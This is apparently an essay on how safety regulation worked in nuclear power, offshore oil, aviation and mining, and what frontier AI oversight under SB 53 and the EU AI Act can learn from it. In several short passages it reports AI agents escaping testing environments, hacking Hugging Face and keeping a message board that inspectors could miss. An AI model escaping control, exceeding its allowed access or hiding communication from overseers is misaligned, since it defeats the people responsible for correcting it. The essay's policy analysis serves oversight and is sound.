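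It is hard to know how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC also changed its methods after 1979, for example by stationing at least two inspectors at each site. Every plant was subject to both INPO and the NRC's new methods, so there is no comparison group. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity. That probably made safety work easier to fund than it would be at an AI developer whose precautions delay a product.

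Critics thought the government had done too little. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, accuses the NRC of leaving serious problems unresolved for years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that a Republican Congress attacked the tougher enforcement in the 1990s.

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes at Davis-Besse happened to find a cavity about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining wasn't designed for that purpose, and it had started to bulge and crack.

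GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, investigated why the NRC had missed this. The corrosion had probably taken several years, and during that time the NRC consistently rated the operator, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" and therefore inspected the plant less. The NRC's inspectors on site had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with them, but didn't understand what the deposits meant. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had concluded in 1993 that plants would notice leaks before they caused serious corrosion, and the NRC had agreed.

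The NRC had come close to ordering a shutdown that would have revealed the hole. In 2001, after another plant discovered cracked tubes, the agency asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to keep its plant running until a refueling stop late the following March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency compromised and let it run until mid-February. The risk estimate behind this decision was above the level the NRC generally accepted, and GAO found that the estimate was too low.

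INPO blamed the damage on the plant putting production ahead of safety, and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned this because someone leaked INPO's report to the New York Times (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). INPO's secrecy may have made plants more candid with its inspectors, but it also stopped outsiders from comparing its findings with the government's. When the campaign group Public Citizen did compare them for 56 sites in 1993, it reported numerous disparities, according to a review sent out by the NRC's chairman, Selin.

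FirstEnergy had to replace the lid and change the safety culture before restarting the plant, and paid a fine of more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The plant stayed closed for two years. In 2006, the operating company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

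The NRC also had to consider whether it should inspect attitudes as well as equipment. In 1998, the commissioners told staff not to assess the competence of a plant's managers. In 2003, NRC staff said that only one of their regulatory documents dealt directly with safety culture, a 1989 policy statement that they couldn't enforce. The agency made safety culture part of its routine oversight in 2006.

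### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Before 1988, Britain had detailed rules for equipment on oil platforms, and the department that inspected the platforms also promoted oil production. An inspector visited Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, in June 1988 and found little wrong. On July 6, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Gas leaked and exploded, killing 167 people.

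Two neighboring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the connected pipelines after the fire started. Their managers could have stopped the flow but were reluctant to halt production without approval from shore.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operator be required to write a safety case. The operator would have to identify everything that could cause a major accident and show that it had made each risk as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. For example, the operator would work out how long the crew's shelter could keep out smoke and flames from a gas fire, and whether that was long enough for everyone to escape.

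Britain adopted this system in 1992 and had its general workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, check the cases. Like SB 53, the system makes companies analyze their own risks. The big difference is that a platform can't operate until the regulator accepts its case.

*Changing Business as Usual* reports that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate for offshore workers per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that regulation makes a difference, but it is weaker evidence for safety cases, because the European figure includes Norway and the Netherlands, which had their own systems. Most fatal offshore accidents also kill one or two people, so the difference may mainly reflect falls and crane accidents rather than disasters.

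A company can reduce routine accidents and still be at risk of a disaster. BP reported that its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded preventing personal injuries but neglected the equipment that could explode.

Britain therefore also counts leaks of oil and gas, since a disaster like Piper Alpha starts with one. The Health and Safety Executive recorded 61 of the more serious leaks in 2008–09 and 85 the next year, so safety cases hadn't removed the danger. In 2003, a gas pipe burst on BP's Forties Alpha platform. The gas didn't explode as it had on Piper Alpha, because the day was windy and nothing ignited it. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode. An engineer who had been on board later said that no one was "ever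 asked to cut corners", but that the pressure to save money often led to it.

### Deepwater Horizon and the walruses

The United States kept its older equipment rules for another two decades. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, based many of them on standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), which was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that API's standards increasingly reflected what almost any operator could easily achieve. The regulator tried for years to make companies adopt a full safety management system, but API resisted.

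On April 20, 2010, gas surged up a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven people. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed. There were no meaningful federal rules for testing such cement or for the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether anything flows in. The crew did run this test, but they got a worrying result and persuaded themselves that it was harmless.

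A survey a few weeks before the explosion had found the rig's crew relatively strong on safety, but 46% of those surveyed thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. On the day of the explosion, managers were visiting the rig to praise its crew for seven years without a serious injury.

The law required BP to have a plan for a large spill in the Gulf. BP's plan was 582 pages long, and the regulator had approved it. In it, BP listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live in the Gulf, and recommended an expert who had died in 2005. BP also claimed that its contractors could recover almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Federal scientists later estimated that skimming ships recovered about 3% of the oil over the entire spill. A House committee found that ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had almost identical plans.

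These plans are an extreme example of documents that companies write but don't integrate into their decisions. If anyone at BP had used the plan to decide which ships and equipment to buy, they would presumably have noticed that it mentioned walruses. The regulator's approval made this worse by giving BP a reason to think it had done enough.

The government broke up the Minerals Management Service and made safety-management systems compulsory in October 2010. In 2013, it required companies to let any worker stop a job that posed an imminent danger, and to have independent auditors check their systems. In 2016, it issued new rules for blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, but it relaxed some of those rules in 2019.

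The oil companies also changed their equipment. Four of them committed $1 billion to a shared system for capping a leaking well, which none of them had in April 2010. The companies were less willing to copy INPO. The commission recommended an industry safety institute and considered its separation from API essential, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within API.

It is much harder to establish whether blowouts became less likely. The Gulf had gone more than 30 years without a spill on this scale, so a decade without another would prove little. A better measure is how often companies lose control of a well. This happened 79 times in the American part of the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, or nearly six times a year. Those numbers were available before the disaster, but neither the industry nor the regulator treated them as a reason to change what they were doing.

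### The Nimrod's safety case

By the early 2000s, Britain's Ministry of Defence required safety cases for its aircraft as well. BAE Systems wrote one for the Nimrod, a patrol plane that had been flying since 1969. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's project team and its outside adviser, QinetiQ, didn't check properly. They all assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document that belief.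 An AI developer whose models have never caused a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by people who knew the equipment. He also criticized the ministry for letting budget cuts and reorganizations distract it from safety. The ministry created an independent Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made named senior officers personally responsible for whether their aircraft were safe to fly.

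At least one later decision suggests that this changed more than the paperwork. In 2014, the Royal Air Force grounded almost 150 training gliders because it couldn't be sure that they were airworthy, even though they hadn't crashed. Eight years earlier, the RAF had kept flying the Nimrod without good evidence that it was airworthy.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

Flying became far safer in the second half of the twentieth century. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and about 4 or 5 by 1991, even though flights had increased at least tenfold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) couldn't check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorized some of the manufacturers' engineers to approve designs on its behalf. The commission praised this in 2011 as a good example of industry and government sharing experts.

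Boeing was then about to start work on the 737 MAX. Boeing gave the plane new software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. Late in development, Boeing made the software more powerful, though it still relied on one sensor at a time. The pilots' manual didn't explain the software. The sensor readings were wrong on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

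The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA engineers didn't fully understand the plane's flight-control software when the agency approved the plane. Boeing's engineers understood it, but those who acted for the FAA were still Boeing employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

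There was also a near miss the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same plane had the same fault and its crew regained control with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the software could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. As at Davis-Besse, officials had a worrying estimate and the power to act, but waited. They let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

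In 2020, Congress passed a law that limited the FAA's delegation of its work to companies and protected the company engineers who do that work. The law also ordered an expert panel to study Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing's safety-management documents followed the official guidance, but many employees didn't understand the system or their part in it. A reorganization had made it harder for managers to interfere with the engineers who acted for the FAA, but managers could still retaliate against them.

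Seven weeks before the report came out, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA responded by capping Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month until October 2025. Boeing receives most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so the cap put pressure on the people who set production schedules in a way few fines could.

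### Does frontier AI have the same conditions?

Four conditions seem to have helped where rules took hold: someone counted near misses, the regulator had enough expertise, the whole industry shared the consequences of a failure, and someone had the authority to stop work. The table gives a rough judgment of each case.

| | Near misses counted? | Expert regulator? | Shared consequences? | Authority to stop work? |
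|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power after 1979 | Yes | Yes, plus peer inspectors | Strong | Yes, but sometimes used late |
| North Sea oil after 1992 | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Yes |
| US offshore oil before 2010 | Yes, with little effect | No | Strong, but underestimated | Rarely used |
| Nimrod before 2006 | Partly | No independent one | Weak | Rarely used |
| Boeing before 2019 | Yes | Yes, but stretched | Weak | Yes, but used late |
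| Frontier AI in 2026 | Partly, often in private | Limited | Weak so far | In the EU, but not under the state laws |

AI companies have the most to gain from studying near misses. NRC staff told the 2003 meeting that research had found about ten near misses for every accident, though they weren't sure of the figure. If a pump fails, for example, NRC engineers work out what else would have had to go wrong for the core to melt, and estimate the chance of that. A result of 0.001 means the fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. NRC analysts still test every year whether such events are becoming more common.

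OpenAI evidently counts the times it has lost control of agents, but nobody can yet estimate how likely an escaped agent was to cause a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, know most of the steps between a broken pump and a meltdown.

Fast technical change makes even a simple count of incidents hard to interpret. American reactors stay in one place for decades and use a small number of designs, so a shutdown in 2007 meant much the same as one in 1985. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, doubted that oil companies could copy all of INPO because they kept moving to new places and new technologies. AI changes even faster. If escapes doubled after a new model arrived, the developer might have become careless, or the model might just be better at escaping. Technical change can also weaken a safety case, because its evidence may describe a model the company has since retrained.

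Peer inspection should be easier in AI than in nuclear power, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while INPO had to win over 26 utilities. INPO also shows how inspectors could keep up with the industry's knowledge. In 2010, it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, paid salaries comparable to the industry's, and borrowed about 60 people from its members. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable arrangement.

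But most utilities didn't compete with one another for customers, so they could let another utility's engineers inspect their control rooms. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would learn things that Google wants to know. Oil companies raised this objection to creating their own version of INPO, and they also feared that cooperating might break antitrust law. An AI version would probably need more permanent staff and fewer people borrowed from companies.

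The larger obstacle is that an accident at one AI company doesn't yet seem to threaten the others. The American nuclear industry stopped growing for three decades after Three Mile Island, but OpenAI released a more capable model within about two months after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its competitors had little reason to fear for their own survival, and may have hoped to win some of its customers. A much worse accident could make them fear for their survival, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities, but the new laws are meant to prevent such an accident.

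Authority to stop work is the easiest condition to create by law, and the US Navy's SUBSAFE program is a good model for it. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. It set up SUBSAFE after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Under the program, the manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can only choose from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks compliance. By 2011, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under the program. None of the AI laws requires this separation, though OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause a run after a serious unresolved alert is a step toward it.

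The Davis-Besse and 737 MAX cases suggest that the European Commission may hesitate to use its power to withdraw a model when the evidence is uncertain and withdrawal is expensive. The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so its staff used rules meant for changes to a plant's license. GAO recommended that the NRC write such guidance, but the NRC disagreed. Similarly, the EU AI Act doesn't specify which test result or incident should lead the Commission to withdraw a model.

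## When does compliance become box-ticking, and how can one tell?

Compliance tends to become box-ticking when a law is vague about what counts as success and officials can check paperwork more easily than decisions. SB 53 fits that description, but the outcome still varies a lot between companies. Some Australian mines had far worse safety records than others under the same corporate rules, and Australian firms that a regulator had investigated built more complete compliance systems than firms it had not investigated. Outsiders need evidence about particular decisions to tell real compliance from box-ticking, and AI companies keep most of that evidence private.

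### How an office becomes proof of compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. But Congress didn't clearly define discrimination, so an employer that wanted to obey couldn't look up what a fair promotion system had to contain. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded, beginning with her 1992 article "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures".

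In her account, an employer starts by creating a visible structure, such as an equal-opportunity office or a grievance procedure. This shows good faith and leaves managers free to hire much as before. Lawyers and personnel managers then recommend the same structure to other employers, especially if it has survived a lawsuit, and soon a company without one looks negligent. By the time an employee sues and a judge has to decide whether the employer took the law seriously, employers have largely decided for themselves what the law requires of them. The judge sees the kind of office that every respectable employer has and counts it in the employer's favor.

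In 1992, Edelman used a survey of 346 American organizations to trace how equal-opportunity offices and rules spread. The survey showed that employers created these structures, but not that judges accepted them. Evidence about judges came from "When Organizations Rule" (2011), in which Edelman and colleagues analyzed more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence against discrimination, sometimes without asking whether they worked. In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a partial defense against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care, which in practice usually means having a policy and a complaints procedure.

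*Organizations and Law* (2024), an introduction to Edelman's work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, lists three features of laws that leave companies to work out what compliance means: ambiguous terms, constraints on procedures, and weak enforcement. SB 53 has all three. AI companies seem to be about halfway through the process Edelman describes, since the largest have published frameworks and METR offers a template for others to copy. No court has yet decided whether having a framework shows that a developer took proper care. Judges may decide that it does not, as some did with grievance procedures.

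American law often reduces a company's liability if it has a compliance program. In "Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance" (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that if judges can't tell a good program from a bad one, companies have a reason to buy the cheapest one that will pass. The public is then still exposed to the misconduct, and companies spend a lot of money on programs that don't prevent it.

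Intel's program for complying with competition law is an extreme example. Many people considered it a national model, according to *The Criminalization of Compliance*, a law review article. But New York's attorney general alleged that executives had told colleagues to be careful what they wrote and to delete messages after reading them. The complaint argued that the program's actual effect was to "school Intel executives in cover-up". (Intel later settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.)

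In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar, explained how audits can make box-ticking worse. Auditors often can't observe the work itself, so they check the company's system for controlling it. The company then arranges its work to leave records that an auditor can follow, whether or not those records make anything safer.

*Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, is about plans for disasters that nobody has much experience with, such as a huge oil spill in open water. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" because they mainly reassure the public that experts are in control, though the people who write them may be sincere. BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico carelessly listed walruses, which don't live there, but a carefully edited plan might have been just as useless, because nobody knew how to recover that much oil. An AI company's plan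 for regaining control of a model capable of causing a catastrophe could have the same problem.

### Two ways for paper and safety to come apart

Sociologists call a gap between what an organization formally does and what actually happens *decoupling*. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that researchers had concentrated on only one kind, *policy–practice decoupling*, in which a company has a policy and doesn't follow it. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) calls this the "classic" notion. In a second kind, *means–ends decoupling*, the company follows its policy faithfully, but the policy does little for the goal.

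Suppose an AI developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons. Skipping the tests before a busy launch would be policy–practice decoupling. Means–ends decoupling would be running every test when the tests are written exams that don't predict whether a model could help somebody in a laboratory. SB 53 sets a fine for skipping the tests but not for choosing tests that measure the wrong thing.

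Means–ends decoupling is also harder to notice, particularly where nobody can measure results. The staff are busy, the records are complete and everyone may believe the work is useful.

Companies that fail to follow their own policies don't always do so deliberately. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressures failed to follow their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Managers tended to fake compliance when outsiders knew much less than they did, and to muddle through when outsiders wanted conflicting things. AI companies face both conditions. Officials know much less than developers do, and governments that want caution often also want their own country's companies to stay ahead.

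### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and its vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. At the urging of the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP created and paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries.

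The panel distinguished between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety is about accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment, for example by replacing corroded pipes or making sure alarms work. A refinery could have no falls and still be at high risk of an explosion.

BP worked hard at personal safety. Injury rates had improved significantly, and managers had taught the workforce to care about them. But managers also treated the injury rate as the main measure of process safety, which gave them false confidence. Texas City is a good example of means–ends decoupling because BP took its success in one worthwhile effort as evidence about a different danger.

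Managers had other warnings. Texas City had two other fatal accidents in 2004, and BP had serious process incidents at Grangemouth in Scotland in 2000. BP also collected some figures relevant to explosions, but apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied. Staff combined the figures from different refineries as reports moved up the company, so senior executives might see an acceptable average without learning which refinery was in trouble.

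BP's audits could have exposed the problem, but they mostly checked whether each refinery had the management systems the law required. The panel saw no sign that auditors checked whether those systems worked. Some findings recurred in later audits, which suggests that managers had not fixed the underlying causes.

Texas City is a mixed case, because BP's refineries also failed to follow company standards on time, including those for inspecting equipment and for critical alarms, which is ordinary policy–practice decoupling. The panel didn't investigate the cause of the explosion, so it can't show that misreading the injury rate led to it. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the cause, called on BP to use new indicators of safety and to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

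For an AI company, the equivalent of the injury rate might be the share of harmful requests that its chatbot refuses. This number is easy to collect, customers care about it, and engineers can improve it every month. But it is almost useless for predicting whether agents will break out of a testing environment.

### The same rules at different mines

Vague rules do not seem to lead to box-ticking every time, because results can vary widely under the same rules. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, found large differences even within one company when they visited 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies and interviewed 151 managers and workers there.

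Gunningham and Sinclair studied a mining company they call Minerals Inc, which had the same safety standards, management system and audits at every mine. They scored five of its mines on audit results and five years of injury figures, and the worst mine did twice as badly as the best. Minerals Inc had reduced its recorded incidents overall, so the system probably did some good, but much less at some mines than at others.

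Mistrust between workers and managers was very high at all three low-scoring mines, unlike at the other two. Some workers didn't report incidents because they feared they would "get nailed for something". A lot also depended on the deputies, the most junior managers, who spent their shifts underground with crews they had once belonged to. When a deputy put safety ahead of production, a supervisor might tell him off for it. One deputy who felt his superiors had withdrawn their support said he wouldn't let it happen again. Middle managers often saw the safety system as paperwork that took time away from their real job, and let overdue safety actions pile up.

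The other company, Coal Company, had left safety largely to its individual mines until recently. Its best mine also scored about twice as well as its worst, so Minerals Inc's uniform system hadn't obviously made its mines more alike. At one Coal Company mine, workers had to fill in a safety card before each new job, but many said managers got angry if they took the time to do it. Counting the cards presumably wouldn't have revealed this problem.

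These studies can't prove that mistrust caused the bad results, since frequent injuries at a mine will also cause mistrust. *A Cluster of Mistrust*, by the same researchers, again found mistrust and poor safety together at ten coal mines across three companies. The pattern also appears at BP, where the Baker panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at the company's Cherry Point refinery but not at its Texas City refinery.

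### What a regulator's visit changes

Since 1991, Australia's competition regulator has encouraged companies to set up systems for obeying competition and consumer law. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, asked 999 large firms which of 21 elements of such a system they had.

| Element | Firms that had it |
|---|---|
| Defined system for handling customers' complaints | 91% |
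| Written compliance policy | 45% |
| Managers asked to report regularly on compliance | 26% |
| Systematic outside audits for breaches | 17% |
| Employees disciplined for breaking the policy in the past five years | 12% |

Nearly half of the firms had a quarter of the elements or fewer, and only 6% had more than three quarters. Parker and Nielsen called the systems "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Companies have commercial reasons to want the most common element anyway. The rarest elements were those that could get an employee into trouble, although some firms may have disciplined nobody because nobody broke the policy.

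The real picture may be worse, because the firms were describing themselves. *Framing Effects of Professionalism* (2012), a later paper on the same survey, notes that only 43% of the firms replied and that people may give answers that make them look good.

Firms that the regulator had investigated in the previous six years had more training, more reporting to managers and more discipline. Investigations were rare. In 2003–04, the regulator received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. Lawyers told Parker and Nielsen that clients often improved their programs after an investigation to reduce the penalty, so some of the investigated firms' improvements may have been for show. However, firms with more of the formal elements also reported doing more to manage compliance in practice.

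Another Australian study, *Regulating Law Firm Ethics*, found that clients' complaints fell sharply after New South Wales required some law firms to assess how well they managed their ethical duties. But the grade a firm gave itself made no difference to the fall in complaints. Perhaps looking for problems helped even the firms that had done little before, or perhaps the grades were inaccurate. Either way, a regulator would have learned very little from the grades, even though the requirement seems to have worked.

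### When a symbol gains force

An office that a company creates for show may still gain real influence, which critics of symbolic compliance can underestimate. The person hired may believe in the job, and she has a title, a budget and a written policy to quote to managers who would rather ignore her.

Employment law offers some evidence for this. In "Best Practices or Best Guesses?" (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and performance reviews did the least to bring women and Black people into management. Making a person or committee responsible did the most, and it also made training and other programs more effective. So a program that does little at one company can be useful at another where someone is responsible for it.

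Outsiders can also hold a company to a document it wrote for appearances. The Midas Project could complain about OpenAI's missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had written the tiers down, and the company then had to defend itself in public. Companies can respond by keeping their promises or by making them vaguer. Zhu found companies loosening many commitments, which suggests that they often choose the latter.

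### Testing an AI company

A published framework can't show whether anyone follows it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* says that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". A useful test of compliance therefore needs records or testimony from inside the company.

The most important question is whether a risk finding has ever delayed or altered a model. Good evidence would include the dated test result and the dated launch plans from before and after it. One example isn't enough, because a company could describe the launch it postponed and omit nine that it didn't. An outsider would need a list of every serious finding over, say, a year, and what the company did about each. An empty list might mean that the models were safe or that the tests were too weak to find anything. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing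 alignment results, so it has at least one example, but the public can't see which other findings it decided to accept.

Even with a complete list, someone would have to compare the AI company's test scores with its near misses to catch BP's mistake of measuring the wrong danger. If the models that score best on control tests escape just as often as the others, the tests aren't measuring the risk of escape.

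It also matters who can overrule the risk staff. An organization chart shows only who officially has that power. To learn how it is used in practice, an outsider would need a record of disagreements showing who objected, who decided and why. If the record shows that executives have never overruled anyone, the staff may be powerful, or they may have learned not to object. Private interviews could help distinguish the two, especially with people who once tried to stop something. The mine deputies' experience suggests asking those people what happened to them afterwards.

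Thresholds mean little if a company can move them once it has seen a model's results. To rule this out, somebody outside the company needs a dated copy of the thresholds and the test plan from before testing began. They also need a log of every test, because a company that runs a test ten ways can report only the mildest result. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice in quick succession. It may have had good reasons, since a threshold can turn out to be badly worded, but a company in that position could publish each model's result under both the old and new wording. OpenAI's disputed reading of its autonomy condition is a harder case, because the company explained that reading in the same report that announced GPT-5.3-Codex.

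Finally, an outsider could check whether engineers use the document. The outsider could choose some of the people who run the tests and ask them, without their managers present, which result would make them stop and whom they would call. Their answers should match the framework. Test plans and launch checklists should refer to it, and schedules should leave time for the work, unlike those of the miners with their safety cards. A drill would be better evidence. To test OpenAI's new rule about pausing runs, for example, somebody could trigger a serious alert one night without warning and see whether the run stops.

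## Does outside checking keep compliance honest?

Outside checking can make companies more honest and safer, but much depends on who chooses and pays the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported false passing results. When researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid, most of the false reports disappeared and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

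SB 53 doesn't require any routine outside checks. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and California is considering much stronger oversight. The Gujarat experiment suggests how to keep auditors honest, but not how to write a good standard for them to check against.

### Who pays the auditor?

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, sample air and wastewater, and send the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because they barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator take away a dishonest auditor's certificate.

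Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, randomly putting about half of 473 plants under a new system. The researchers assigned these plants auditors at random instead of letting them choose their own. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

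The independent rechecks showed how bad the old system was. The table gives the results for dust from boiler chimneys.

| Share of dust readings | Auditors | Independent recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old system: just within the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New system: just within the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have reported whatever number would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had no reason to please the owner. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

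Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

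Honest reports changed only the dirtiest plants' behavior because the regulator was much more likely to penalize those plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If the plant still chose its auditor, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still win business, even with rechecks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

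### Would more inspections do the same?

The same team also tried a simpler remedy in Gujarat, sending more government inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often.

The regulator already had some idea of which plants polluted most. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator's information was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

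Random inspections have worked better in American workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales.

The Department of Labor's review of the study rates its evidence as moderate because it wasn't quite a randomized experiment. The researchers never had the list from which officials had drawn the names, so they had to build their own comparison group, and inspectors had some say over which visits to carry out. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the drop in injuries.

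A later study by the same researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), supports this. It found that a randomly allocated inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The safety agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces more carefully.

Random visits may have had more effect in California than in Gujarat because the California visits that Levine and colleagues studied were all in industries with high injury rates, so even a randomly chosen workplace was dangerous. In Gujarat, many of the extra visits went to plants the regulator was unlikely to penalize.

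A government could inspect every frontier developer because there are so few. It would still need good information to choose well which models, tests and internal systems to examine. An inspector who visited OpenAI in June 2026 and picked a few test runs at random could easily have missed the agents' message board.

### When do companies keep their own promises?

SB 53 relies on companies to follow plans they wrote themselves, and there is some evidence on when this works. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

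Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

These findings are partly encouraging for SB 53, because the leading AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily. But SB 53 doesn't provide for close surveillance, and the companies that most need better practices are probably the least likely to keep their promises. The study is weaker evidence than the work in Gujarat because it wasn't an experiment, and regulators may watch some plants more closely for reasons that also affect compliance.

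### What does "trust but verify" mean in California?

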